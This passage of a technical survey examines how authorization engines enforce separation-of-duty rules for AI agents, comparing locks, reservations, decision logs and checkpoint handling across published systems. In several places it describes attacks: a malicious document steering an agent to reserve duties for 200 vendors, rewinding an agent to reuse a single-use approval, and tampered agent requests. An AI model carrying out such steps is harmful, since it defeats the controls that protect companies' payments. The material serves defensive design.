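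FACADE never restarts a request that changes nothing, so the worker can send the answer straight to the client. Requests that do make changes can starve if later requests keep reading the same attribute. To prevent this, Bui and colleagues hold back new requests that might read an attribute while a change to it is pending. Decat's algorithm does not prevent frequent changes from repeatedly restarting other requests. This could affect a busy principal like payables, because nearly all its calls change its own list of duties.

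Each request gets its timestamp from the clock of the first coordinator that handles it. If the client can predict which object will not change, FACADE sends the request to that object's coordinator first. A's timestamp would then come from vendor 311's coordinator and B's from payment 88's, and one of those clocks may be slow.

A slow clock does no harm under the rule that forbids both duties in either order. Suppose the bank change finishes with timestamp 100 and a later approval gets timestamp 90. The approval has to change payables' list of duties, so the comparison with the read timestamp detects the conflict. Under the one-way rule, which forbids only an approval after a bank change, an approval need not change any attribute, so it would read the old version and pass. The result would be serializable but would break the guarantee's timing condition.

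### How the two algorithms compare

Bui and colleagues wrote both algorithms in DistAlgo, an extension of Python, and ran them on three desktop PCs with Intel Core 2 Quad processors. A tenth of the requests changed an attribute. The PCs had only two coordinators between them, so Bui and colleagues simulated ten by giving the two objects in each request a one-in-ten chance of sharing a coordinator.

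| Measure | FACADE | Decat's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency with one client | 37.7 ms | 91.1 ms |
| Network messages per request | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Highest throughput, 1,000 objects | 344 requests/s | 318 requests/s |
| Throughput, 200 objects | 295 requests/s | 305 requests/s |
| Restarts in 5,000 requests, 1,000 objects | 1 | 1 |
| Restarts in 5,000 requests, 200 objects | 16 | 6 |

With fewer objects, requests are more likely to conflict, and FACADE loses its small lead in throughput. The 16 restarts can't explain the 14% drop, since they affected only about 0.3% of requests. Most of the loss probably comes from requests waiting for each other.

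The absolute figures are of little use for planning because the processors date from the late 2000s and Bui and colleagues say Python's processing time makes up a large part of the latency. Decat and colleagues' version in Scala, a faster language, added at most about 14 milliseconds.

The number of messages doesn't depend on the hardware. When the objects have different coordinators, a client using FACADE normally waits for three network messages in a row, compared with six in Decat's algorithm. Between data centres 50 milliseconds apart, the three extra messages would add about 150 milliseconds, regardless of the programming language. Within one building, the difference would be too small to matter for most payments.

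### Rules and failures that they do not cover

Both algorithms allow only two objects per request, and FACADE as published can change only one of them. The basic rule for vendor 311 fits, because the list of duties and the monthly total can both be attributes of payables. But suppose the company also wants to apply the rule to Maria, the employee who started payables. An approval then involves three objects (payables, Maria and the payment) and changes the histories of both principals, which neither algorithm can handle without an extension. A rule about vendors with a common owner has a similar problem if the approval must read the vendor's record as well as the payment's.

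Neither group worked out in detail how to recover from crashes. In Decat's algorithm, the resource's coordinator commits its changes before the subject's coordinator does, so a crash between the two commits could leave an update half applied. Bui and colleagues sketch a partial remedy for FACADE, in which the coordinator stores each request's identifier and decision together with the changes. A client that gets no reply can then resend the request and receive the original decision.

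A restarted coordinator also has an empty list of recent updates. If a worker then reads a lagging copy of the database, it may miss a bank change that the coordinator committed just before the crash. The coordinator should either wait for the copies to catch up before it accepts new requests, or have the workers read from the main copy until they do.

Adding or removing a server creates another risk, because the hash uses the current list of servers to assign each payable to a coordinator. If one client has the old list and another has the new one, A's and B's calls can go to different coordinators, and neither will detect the conflict. The company can avoid this by draining the old requests before it switches to the new list, as with a change of conflict-key names.

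### Replicas that accept changes independently

Some databases let every replica accept changes immediately and merge them later. Weber and Bieniusa's ACGreGate controls access on top of such a database. If two replicas assign different permissions to the same user for the same object at the same time, the merge keeps only the permissions that appear in both sets. In their test, ACGreGate completed 1,079 operations a second without contacting a central server.

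This merge can't enforce the duty-conflict rule. Suppose payables starts with permission to perform both duties on vendor 311, and each replica removes the other duty when payables performs one:

```
Replica 1, after the bank change:   { change bank details }
Replica 2, after the approval:      { approve payment }
After the merge:                    { }
```

By the time Payables is barred from both duties, it has already performed them. Weber and Bieniusa recognize that decisions which depend on earlier decisions need a single order of operations, which ACGreGate does not provide. They object to FACADE because coordination reduces availability and because FACADE's latency of about 37 milliseconds is too high for their applications. The first objection applies to any system that enforces this rule, and the second is based on the slow Python version.

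Another option they discuss is to accept every operation and undo the forbidden ones later. But they point out that a bank can't undo a withdrawal once the customer has left with the cash. A company likewise can't undo a payment that has left its account.

### Consistency tokens in current authorization services

Google's Zanzibar, which stores permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube, also relies on many replicas. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues report in *Zanzibar* that the system holds more than two trillion entries and answers 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. Most answers come from nearby replicas that may be slightly out of date.

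An old copy can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, and Charlie then adds confidential text. If a server checks Bob's access against the old list, Bob can read the new text. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a *consistency token*, called a "zookie", that encodes a time. The application stores the token with the new version of the document and sends it with later checks. Zanzibar may answer from any copy at least as recent as the token.

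Open-source systems based on Zanzibar offer similar choices, but their defaults favour speed. AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB, explains in *Consistency is the key to performance and safety* that each request can specify the fastest answer (the default), data at least as fresh as a token, an exact snapshot, or full consistency. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* likewise describes a default that uses cached data when possible. Auth0 FGA's *Query Consistency Modes* warns that the service's two layers of cache can return an old result for up to 20 seconds. An engine that used this default could allow a payment many seconds after it had recorded the bank change.

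Project Kessel's *Consistency model* describes a stricter mode for critical decisions. In this mode, the service itself looks up the token for the last committed state, so the caller doesn't have to track it.

A token can stop the engine from reading a copy that lacks the bank change when B's call arrives at 300 milliseconds, but only if the company stores the token where B's check will find it. AuthZed recommends storing it beside the resource in the application's database. But if A's token is on vendor 311's row, a check that reads only payment 88's row won't find it. The token should be stored with the conflict key, `duty:payables:311`, because both calls share it.

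Tokens don't help when the calls overlap. Neither call has written anything yet, so there is no newer token to send, and even fully consistent checks will find an empty history for both.

Zanzibar has a special check for content changes that always uses the latest data. Pang and colleagues say this check need not be in the same transaction as the change it authorizes. That is reasonable for documents, because editing one doesn't normally alter who may edit it. But under a separation-of-duty rule, an allowed action changes the answer to the next request, so the engine must record the action before it can safely answer that request.

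Zanzibar's write interface can do this with a "lock tuple", an ordinary entry that programs use to detect competing writes. For vendor 311, the engine would keep payables' duties and a lock tuple under one object:

1. Read the duties and the lock tuple.
2. Apply the rule. If it allows the call, send the new duty and an update to the lock tuple, on condition that nobody has modified the lock tuple since step 1.
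3. If the write fails, go back to step 1.

A and B may both read an empty history, but only one of their writes can succeed. If A's write comes first, B's fails, and on the second attempt the engine reads the bank change and refuses the payment. Every program that records a duty must update the lock tuple, and the engine must not return "allow" until its write has succeeded.

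## Reserving a duty while an action or an approval is pending

Locks and validation work well when the engine can check, record and apply a call within milliseconds. Some calls take far longer, for example because a tool runs for several minutes or because the manager who must approve a change of bank details is in a meeting. The engine must then keep its decision valid for longer than it can sensibly hold a lock.

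### Why the engine can't just hold a lock

In PostgreSQL, a transaction that needs a lock waits until the holder finishes, however long that takes. The PostgreSQL manual therefore advises against keeping transactions open while waiting for a user. If the engine held the lock on `duty:payables:311` for half an hour, every other call by payables about vendor 311 would wait, and each would tie up a database connection. A broken connection would also release the lock and leave no record that a bank change is pending.

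Waiting for a language model causes similar trouble. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, contrasts database transactions that finish in microseconds with model responses that take seconds to minutes. *CoAgent* tested ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. When agents kept their locks until they finished, they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and worked only 1.04 times as fast as agents running one after another. Optimistic validation was slower than running the agents in turn, because each failed check discarded all the agent's work.

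### The life cycle of a reservation

A *reservation* is a durable claim on a duty or an amount, which the engine makes before the action and later uses up or releases. It replaces one long transaction with two short ones:

```
begin transaction
    lock "duty:payables:311"
    read the duties payables has performed or reserved for vendor 311
    if they include the other duty:    record "deny"
    otherwise:                         record a reservation for this duty
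commit

wait for the manager, holding no lock

begin transaction
    lock "duty:payables:311"
    if the state is still "reserved":  apply the effect, set the state to "used"
    otherwise:                         refuse the call
commit
```

During the wait, the reservation is an ordinary committed row, so any later check on payables and vendor 311 will find it, even after a crash.

| State | When the engine sets it | Does it bar the other duty? | Possible next states |
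|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | The check finds no conflict | Yes | Used, released, expired |
| Used | The action takes effect | Yes, permanently | None |
| Released | The manager refuses, or the action has certainly had no effect | No | None |
| Expired | The deadline passes before the action starts | No | None |

Checking for a conflict and creating the reservation must be one atomic step, as with an ordinary decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) sets the same requirement for agents that share a purchase limit.

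A race can also occur when a reservation ends. The manager's approval may arrive as the deadline passes, and the engine must not mark the reservation as both used and expired. The lock in the second transaction prevents this, provided the job that expires old reservations takes the same lock.

*Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, a system that supervises agents on a personal computer and follows this pattern. When an action needs approval, PunkGo calculates how much of the agent's computing budget it will use, reserves that amount, logs the request and creates an entry for the human reviewer, all in one database transaction. Before a call's tool runs, *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' calls, likewise deducts the units the call needs.

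### O'Neil's escrow method

Reservations of this kind go back to O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). In one of his examples, a customer asks an order clerk what ten gross of some item would cost. The clerk wants to work out the full price, confirm that the goods are in stock, and hold them while the customer decides. An ordinary lock would stop everyone else from ordering the item, so the escrow method sets aside only the quantity requested, much as a bank sets aside part of an account's balance.

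A pending order may complete or fall through, so the database keeps track of the lowest and highest values that the stock could end up with. A new request for a quantity $C$ succeeds only if

$$s_{\min} - C \ge L,$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest possible stock and $L$ is the largest minimum that this order or any pending order requires. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 units:

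| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 asks for 50 and requires that 20 remain: refused | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 sets aside 20 and requires that 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Order 1 asks for 20 more: refused | 30 | 100 |
| A return of 30 units is pending | 30 | 130 |
| Order 1 completes | 30 | 80 |
| Order 2 falls through | 50 | 80 |
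| The return completes | 80 | 80 |

The database refuses a request instead of making it wait, so these requests can't deadlock. If an order reserves more than it uses, the unused goods go back into stock when the order completes. When a customer has to make a decision partway through, O'Neil has the database write the reservation to disk before it replies to the program, so a crash can't release the goods while the customer decides.

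### Reserving an amount and reserving a duty

O'Neil's general rule, which also applies to things other than quantities, is that the database may grant a request only if it would remain valid alongside any combination of the requests already granted, in any order. Let $U$ be the set of duties that payables has performed for vendor 311 and $R$ the set it has reserved. The engine may reserve a duty $d$ only if $d$ doesn't conflict with any duty in $U \cup R$. Payables therefore can't have a bank change and a payment approval pending for the vendor at the same time, because both might go ahead.

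Reserving a duty rules out the conflicting duty entirely, whereas reserving part of a spending limit leaves the rest available. One pending change of vendor 311's bank details bars payables from approving any payment to that vendor, however small. If payables instead reserves 500 euros of its 50,000-euro monthly limit, it can still approve payments worth 49,500 euros. The company can also split the limit between A and B in advance and let each spend its share without consulting the other.

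Several reservations for the same duty can coexist, however, since payables may have three payments to vendor 311 awaiting approval. The engine therefore needs a separate row for each call. With only one flag for the duty, refusing one payment would clear the flag while the other two were still pending. The `duty_taken` table has this weakness, so it can't be used as the reservation table without changes.

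The escrow method checks each request against the worst case, comparing a minimum with the lowest possible stock and a maximum with the highest. With duties, the worst case depends on the rule. Under the duty-conflict rule, the engine must treat a pending bank change as if payables had already made it. But if a rule requires another principal to confirm the invoice before payment, the engine must not count a pending confirmation, because it may never go through. A query that returns performed and pending actions without distinguishing them will give the wrong answer for one of these rules.

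### Vendor 311 with a half-hour approval

Suppose A asks at 9:00 to change vendor 311's bank details. The engine finds no conflict and sends the request to a manager. At 9:10 B asks to approve a payment to vendor 311, and at 9:30 the manager answers.

The engine has to store A's call exactly as the manager will see it, including the new account number. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the tool's name and parameters in a snapshot, lets the agent carry on with other work, and resumes from the snapshot after approval. The snapshot keeps the call from changing, but the history can still change before approval, for example if the agent itself makes the conflicting call.

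All four policies below prevent the forbidden pair, but they differ in whose work they delay or waste:

| Policy | B's request at 9:10 | If the manager approves A's change | If the manager refuses it | Calls about other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | Waits | Bank change made, payment refused | Payment allowed at 9:30 | Wait |
| Recheck at 9:30 | Allowed | Bank change refused | No further effect | Proceed |
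| Make B wait | Waits | Bank change made, payment refused | Payment allowed at 9:30 | Proceed |
| Deny B at once | Refused | Bank change made | B has to ask again | Proceed |

*Faramesh* (2026) uses the recheck policy. A human approval only changes the system's recorded state, and the engine then evaluates the action again under the same rules. For vendor 311, the recheck and the bank change must run in the same transaction.

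The engine can make B wait without a lock by storing B's request and coming back to it at 9:30. This suits a payment that isn't due until tomorrow, but an agent that waits for the answer may time out and resend the request.

An immediate refusal lets the agent turn to something else, but it saves model work only if it comes before the model has done that work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) includes a workload in which one agent edited a shared item while another reviewed it. Locking and late validation both discarded the reviewer's result in every session, after the model had done the work.

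Denying B at once also complicates the guarantee. If the manager later refuses the bank change, the engine will have denied B's payment because of an action that never happened. Running the finished calls one at a time would have allowed the payment. The denial satisfies policy-state serializability only if the policy state includes the reservation. The rule should therefore bar an approval if payables has changed the bank details *or has a change pending*.

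### MasuGate's pending-approval experiments

Peng and Wu tested these policies with transfers from team budgets. In a small test, one transfer waited for approval while another request competed for the same budget and 16 transfers used other budgets. With one global lock held throughout the wait, none of the 16 finished before the approval arrived. With rechecking, all 16 finished, but the competing request spent the money first, so the approved transfer failed.

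MasuGate can protect the pending transfer in two ways. A *hold* makes competing transfers from the same budget wait, and a *reservation* lets the engine refuse them immediately if too little money remains. Under both methods, all 16 unrelated transfers finished during the wait and the approved transfer went through. The competing transfer waited about a second under the hold before it was refused, but under the reservation it was refused before the approval arrived.

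The larger test used 64 clients and between 1 and 64 teams. One transfer in ten needed an approval, which took one second. Peng and Wu counted how many approvals lost their basis before the answer came, and what share of unrelated transfers finished within that second. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Policy | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated work finished, 16 teams | Unrelated work finished, 64 teams |
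|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck, global lock | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| Recheck, keyed locks (MasuGate) | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Make competitors wait (MasuGate hold) | 0% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Deny competitors at once (MasuGate reservation) | 0% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

With two, four or eight teams, all the unrelated work finished in time under every policy except the first. The figures were low at 64 teams, which is odd because more teams should mean fewer conflicts. Peng and Wu attribute the lower figures for holds and reservations to queues in their prototype and to the work of coordinating many pending requests in PostgreSQL. Even a slow prototype would have time to clear such a queue during a half-hour approval.

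The figure was 100% because of the test's design. The pending transfers faced competitors for the same budget, and under rechecking those competitors always went through first. Most real approvals would probably have no competitor, so rechecking would invalidate far fewer of them. The tests also reserved money rather than duties. A duty reservation should protect an approval equally well, but it would reject every conflicting call, while a budget reservation rejects only calls that no longer fit the remaining budget.

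The purchasing test described earlier suggests another drawback of rechecking. Both versions of MasuGate committed the same number of workflows, but an average of 13.8 went through human approval when MasuGate used reservations, and only 4.4 when it used rechecking. Peng and Wu don't explain the difference. Perhaps workflows that needed no approval used up the budget and stock while the others waited.

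### Abandoned, expired and hoarded reservations

A reservation stays in place even if the agent that needed it crashes. If A's process crashes before it sends the bank change to the manager, payables can't approve payments to vendor 311 until somebody clears the reservation. The usual remedy is to give the reservation a deadline, like a lease. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends this for locks in general. PunkGo treats a missed deadline as a refusal. But the deadline has to allow for the slowest reasonable manager, so an abandoned reservation may still block legitimate payments for hours.

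Deadlines create a new risk because a reservation can expire while its action is still running. Suppose the reservation expires at 9:40, the manager approves the bank change at 9:39, and the tool needs two minutes to make the change in an outside system. The engine expires the reservation at 9:40 and allows B's payment a few seconds later, and then the bank change goes through. Leases have the same weakness, and the project that develops etcd, a distributed data store, provides two small programs that reproduce it.

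To solve this problem, the engine changes the reservation from "reserved" to "in flight" before the tool starts, and a reservation in flight can't expire. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) use this state in *AID-Guard* for agents' calls to outside services. If the reply gets lost, their system releases the reservation only with proof that the call had no effect and that the service will reject the call if it arrives late, so a reservation may remain in flight until a person finds out what happened. In 30 tests with the payment service Stripe, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment together. The cancellation won every time and Stripe charged nothing, so the tests didn't cover the case where the confirmation wins.

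An action that partly succeeds is easy to mistake for one that failed. The tool might change the account number in the vendor table and then report an error because it couldn't update a second system. If the engine then releases the duty, payables can approve a payment to the new account. When the engine has reserved 500 euros, it can count 300 as used and return 200, but any lasting change uses up a duty in full. Changing the number back doesn't free the duty, since payables has then changed the bank details twice. Tong and colleagues' system avoids some of these cases by rejecting a batch that the service can't apply as a whole, unless the agent splits it into separate calls.

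An agent can also reserve duties that it never uses. Suppose a malicious document causes A to request new bank details for 200 vendors. Until a manager refuses the requests or they expire, payables can't approve payments to any of those vendors. Treasury still can, but if A reserved part of a shared budget, it would block other principals too. A limit on open reservations reduces the damage, but it should apply to each sub-agent separately so that A can't use up B's share. Short deadlines help less, because A can ask again.

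PunkGo discourages mass requests by deducting 20% of the reserved budget whenever a reviewer refuses a request or the deadline passes. In one test, an agent reserved 15 units and lost 3 when the reviewer refused. The deduction also penalizes an agent whose request expires because its manager is on holiday. A duty has no budget value to deduct from, so the company would have to give each agent a separate allowance for requests.

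Agents sometimes abandon reservations by changing their plans. Zhou and Zhang note that older transaction systems assume a retry repeats the same request with the same identifier. After a timeout, an agent may instead change the arguments, split the request or choose another tool. The engine then can't match the new call to the old reservation. It may set aside the same 500 euros twice, and it has to keep both reservations until it determines whether the first call had an effect.

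### When rechecking is the better choice

Rechecking works well when conflicts are rare. With one conflicting request an hour, the chance of an overlap during a half-hour wait is 39%, as given earlier. With one a month, the chance is about 0.07%, so a manager would hardly ever approve something in vain. But a company whose agents often request both duties for the same vendor within minutes of each other should reserve the duty.

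Reservations also do more harm when managers refuse most requests or never answer them, because each reservation then blocks legitimate work for an action that never happens. They also reduce throughput. In a test with no approvals and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, Peng and Wu's prototype completed 86.4 transfers a second without reservations and about 64 with them.

Some facts, such as a principal's risk score or its permission to act, can't be reserved, so an engine that reserves the duty must still recheck them when the approval arrives. PunkGo, for example, keeps the reserved budget after an approval but repeats its permission checks on the action, in case the agent lost its access during the wait.

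## Recording decisions and tying them to effects in outside services

Locks, optimistic validation and reservations all depend on the decision log, because a check can find only the actions already recorded there. The log is easiest to keep accurate when it is in the same database as the effects. But a payment may happen at a bank or payment service, which can't take part in the company's database transaction. The company then has to keep its log consistent with that service despite crashes and lost replies.

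### Why an audit log is not enough

Many companies keep audit logs that a background process writes a few seconds after the tools finish. The delay doesn't matter to an auditor, but it can cause the next separation-of-duty check to allow an action it should block. Suppose payables changes vendor 311's bank details at 9:00:00 and the entry reaches the log at 9:00:05. If payables asks to approve a payment to that vendor at 9:00:03, the check passes because the log doesn't show the change yet. If the background process crashes before 9:00:05, the entry may never arrive, and payables can then approve payments to vendor 311 indefinitely.

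The engine must therefore commit the entry before it returns "allow". It can send copies to an audit store afterwards, but it shouldn't base decisions on them. Tong and colleagues separate authorization from auditing in AID-Guard, their system for agents' calls to outside services. AID-Guard issues signed receipts that let others verify what happened, but a receipt can't authorize anything. If a receipt is missing, the verifier reports that the record is incomplete, rather than that the action had no effect.

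### An entry for vendor 311

An entry for sub-agent A's call might look like this just after the engine allows it:

```
sequence number   1
request           r-5081, from sub-agent A
principal         payables
action            change bank details, vendor 311, new account 4417
conflict key      duty:payables:311
rule version      12
history read      up to 0
decision          allow
outcome           in flight
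```

The harness or the engine, not the model, should assign the request identifier and keep it through every retry. If `r-5081` arrives again, the engine returns the recorded decision if the arguments are the same and rejects the request if they differ.

The entry should contain actual values, not descriptions whose meaning can change. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of agents that return to an earlier state, gives the example of a decision based on the "current timestamp", which has a different value when the agent resumes. A spending rule that refers to "this month" could go wrong in the same way, so the entry should say "2026-12".

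Recording the rule version lets an investigator reproduce the decision. If the company introduced the duty-conflict rule at noon, the engine did not fail by allowing a pair of actions that morning that the rule now forbids.

PostgreSQL's built-in counters assign sequence numbers before transactions commit, so entry 8 can become visible before entry 7. An engine that records having read the history up to entry 8 may then have missed entry 7. To prevent this, the engine should take the number while it holds the lock on the conflict key. Only entries with the same key need a fixed order, so each key can have its own counter, and unrelated calls don't have to wait for a shared one.

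The entry records the decision separately from the outcome because the decision never changes, while the outcome may go from "in flight" to "done", "no effect" or "unknown". An action whose outcome is "in flight" or "unknown" still bars the other duty, as a reservation does. Denials need entries too, so that a retry gets the same answer, but the search for past duties must skip them.

### One transaction when the database is shared

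If the vendors table and the log share a database, the engine can write the entry, already marked "done", and the new account number in one keyed-lock transaction, as before. A crash before the commit removes both changes, so this entry never needs the state "in flight". Peng and Wu use the term *policy-state provider* for the trusted component that supplies a rule's facts and commits the resulting changes together with the effect.

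### Intent first, then dispatch, then outcome

No single commit can cover both the company's log and an outside payment service. If the engine sends the payment before recording it, a crash in between leaves a payment missing from the log. The agent may then pay again, and the engine may let payables change the bank details. If the engine records the payment as done before sending it, a crash in between leaves an entry for a payment it never sent. *Safe to Resume?* describes the same problem for an agent's saved state, where one order can duplicate a payment and the other can skip it.

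The engine should therefore record its intention first:

1. In one transaction, it checks the history, writes the entry as "in flight", and puts the exact request in an *outbox*, a table of messages waiting to go out.
2. A worker program sends the request.
3. The worker records the outcome as "done" or "no effect", or as "unknown" if no reply comes.

The right recovery depends on when the crash happened:

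| Crash | Log after restart | Payment made? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 commits | No entry | No | The agent may ask again |
| After step 1, before the request leaves | In flight | No | Send the request |
| After the payment, before step 3 | In flight | Yes | Record the result, don't pay again |
| After step 3 | Done | Yes | None |

The log looks the same in the two middle rows, but they need opposite treatment. An *idempotency key* solves this problem. It is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no second effect. The service stores the key with the request and its result. When the worker resends the request with the same key, the service returns the stored result if it has already made the payment and otherwise makes the payment. It should refuse a request that reuses the key with different contents.

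The worker should take the key from the log entry, because an agent that invents the key may invent a new one after a restart. *ACRFence* (2026) tested agents with simulated services, including a bank that recognized duplicate transfers by their identifiers. Agents that returned to a saved state repeated a completed action in all ten trials, while agents that never returned to one repeated none.

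Idempotency keys also expire. The email service Resend keeps them for 24 hours, so a worker that retries the next day may send a second message. The keys don't enforce the separation-of-duty rule either, because changing bank details and making a payment are different requests with different keys.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) crashed their system 50 times at each of four points around an effect. None of the 200 trials produced a duplicate, but the effect was missing in all 100 trials where the crash came before the tool ran, including the 50 where the system had already logged the intended effect. The test covered only one process with a local database. In a payment system, a missing effect would delay the payment and might leave a duty reserved, but a person can correct that more easily than a duplicate payment.

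### The history must survive checkpoints and forks

Many harnesses can save an agent's state as a checkpoint and restore it later, or fork the agent into several copies that try different approaches. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere:

```
8:55  The harness saves a checkpoint. Payables has done nothing.
9:00  Payables changes vendor 311's bank details.
9:05  The harness restores the 8:55 checkpoint.
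9:06  Payables asks to approve a payment to vendor 311.
```

If the checkpoint includes the history, the engine finds no bank change at 9:06 and allows the payment. The agent can't warn anyone, because its memory also ends at 8:55. Forking is just as dangerous if each copy gets its own history, since one copy can change the bank details while the other approves the payment.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* has a similar example. A school approves the purchase of one laptop, and its agent authorizes payment to supplier R. The agent then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to consider supplier L. A runtime that checks only the restored workspace may request a second approval, or continue with supplier L even though the payment to R still stands. The solution is an append-only authorization log outside the agent's control. Restoring a checkpoint can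 rebuild the workspace but leaves this log unchanged.

The runtime must also recognize repeated actions. Suppose a restored agent asks to pay 500 euros to vendor 311, and the log already contains such a payment. The request could repeat that payment or be a new one for a different invoice, and its text may not show which. In the paper's design, each call has a trusted link to the action it stands for. Calls copied by a fork or restore keep this link, so they reuse the earlier authorization and result. The paper proves that two records with the same calls, actions and authorizations can require opposite answers if the links differ. An accounts-payable system could link each call to an invoice number from its own records.

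Reusing an authorization adds nothing to the authorization log but does advance the task, so a merge of two branches that was safe a moment earlier may no longer be safe. The runtime therefore rechecks the full record just before a fork, restore or merge takes effect, then switches to the new rules in one atomic step. A call that overlaps the switch runs entirely under either the old rules or the new ones. The paper supports the design with proofs in Lean and 19 tests and measurements.

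Approvals need the same protection. *ACRFence* describes an employee who obtains a manager's single-use approval for a deletion, lets the agent carry it out, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The record that the approval has been used must survive the rewind. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out rules for software that saves and resumes workflows. One of its rules is that a workflow must use each approval answer only once, and it cites bug reports in which this failed.

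Restoring the company's database from a backup is riskier still, because it can erase entries from the log itself. If the restored log ends last night, it will be missing the payments the bank made today. The company should rebuild the missing entries from the outside services' records before the engine allows any more calls.

### AID-Guard: one approval, one effect

AID-Guard follows a call from approval to its final outcome. A user first approves a list of permitted effects. The system then takes each call through four stages:

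| Stage | What AID-Guard does |
|---|---|
| Bind | Ties the evaluated request to one transaction, so that the same evaluation can't start two |
| Reserve and issue | Uses up any required human confirmation, reserves one use of the approval and issues a single-use permit |
| Claim | Exchanges the permit at the component that holds the service's credentials and marks the reservation "in flight" |
| Recheck at commit | Reloads the exact request and has the service confirm that the relevant data haven't changed |

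Each of the first three stages rechecks the facts, because they may have changed since the previous stage. If someone withdraws the approval before AID-Guard commits the request to its outbox, AID-Guard doesn't send the request. Withdrawing the approval after that can't recall the request, because it may already be on its way.

AID-Guard's reservations count how often an approval has been used, but Tong and colleagues don't include a duty-conflict rule. A company could add one at the "reserve and issue" stage by reserving the duty in the same transaction. The payment service wouldn't need any information about the rule, because the company's own log would block the conflicting duty until the outcome was known. The recheck at commit is instead meant to protect facts held by the service, such as the payee on an existing payment.

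If no reply arrives, AID-Guard keeps the reservation. A lookup at the service isn't enough to release it:

```
9:00  The worker sends a payment to vendor 311. No reply arrives.
9:01  A lookup finds no payment, and the engine releases the duty.
9:02  Payables changes vendor 311's bank details.
9:03  The delayed request reaches the service, which makes the payment.
```

Tong and colleagues prevent this with a *delivery fence*, their name for the guarantee that the service will reject a late request. Cancelling the worker's retries isn't enough, because the first request may still be on its way. The service must identify each request, let it be closed permanently, report its final state reliably, and keep that state for as long as recovery might take. With the fence in place, AID-Guard either releases the reservation or transfers it to a single replacement request.

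#### How well it worked

Tong and colleagues made 13 separate changes to live runs, such as substituting a credential or a session. AID-Guard rejected or flagged every one, and none caused an unauthorized effect. They also submitted 44 attacks directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 succeeded without protection and none with it, while all 44 matching legitimate requests went through.

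The researchers tested their system with an outside service using Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. In 210 trials that included repeated, conflicting and duplicate requests, Stripe always held the expected number of payment records. In 30 more trials, they cancelled a payment, tried to confirm it late and then sent a replacement. Stripe rejected every late confirmation and accepted one replacement each time. In another ten trials, they crashed their own system after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before the system had recorded the cancellation. After restarting, the system did not send a replacement until it had looked up the cancellation.

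The experiments provide less evidence about which parts of AID-Guard are necessary. Without the recheck at commit, altered requests got through. But removing the single-use permit or the delivery fence caused no extra effects, because the test service's own protection against duplicates still worked.

The prototype is slow. A protected call took a median of 6.85 seconds, compared with 2.92 seconds without AID-Guard, mainly because AID-Guard repeats checks and saves each step durably. Recovery took an average of 10 seconds after a lost reply and 14.5 seconds when the system had to establish that no effect had occurred.

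Its strictest setting also made agents less useful. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Most of the extra failures happened when the agent called an approved tool with slightly different arguments. A duty-conflict rule alone should cause far fewer such failures, because it depends only on the principal, the action and the vendor.

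### CommitGate: one complete justification

The evidence for an action can come from several places, such as one service that records a manager's approval and another that holds the vendor's record. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate requires at least one complete justification to be valid at the moment of the effect. That justification must include an approval that is still in force and covers this exact action. Any facts that the approval assumed must still hold, any earlier steps it requires must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that the call belongs to.

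Checking these conditions separately can produce an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 is for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 remains in force.

| Check | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Parts of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
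| Is it for the current version? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |

A program that checks each row separately finds a "yes" in both, although no approval now in force covers version 8. Let $V(J,s)$ mean that justification $J$ currently meets condition $s$. CommitGate requires

$$\exists J\;\forall s:\;V(J,s),$$

whereas the faulty program checks only

$$\forall s\;\exists J:\;V(J,s).$$

CommitGate enforces the stronger condition by requiring issuers to label each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to, and by rejecting any mix of evidence from different justifications. This relies on honest issuers, because a service could defeat the check by wrongly labelling approval 3 as covering version 8. One complete justification is enough even if another fails, so withdrawing one manager's approval doesn't block an action that a second manager has independently approved.

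CommitGate checks the evidence before the call reaches the service, but the facts can change right after the check. The service therefore repeats the check in the transaction that applies the effect. If a separate service holds the approvals, that service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the reservation is used up in the transaction that applies the effect.

If somebody withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation stays valid until it expires. With a lifetime of $\tau$ and clocks that are each off by at most $\epsilon$, it can stay valid for up to $\tau+2\epsilon$. For a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 10.002 seconds.

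CommitGate checks only the facts that its policy lists. For vendor 311, the policy would have to require that payables has neither performed nor reserved the other duty. Without this requirement, the bank change and the payment could each have a complete justification. The reservation must also bar the other duty in the decision log, or payables could take up that duty before the reservation expires.

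#### The 17 advisories

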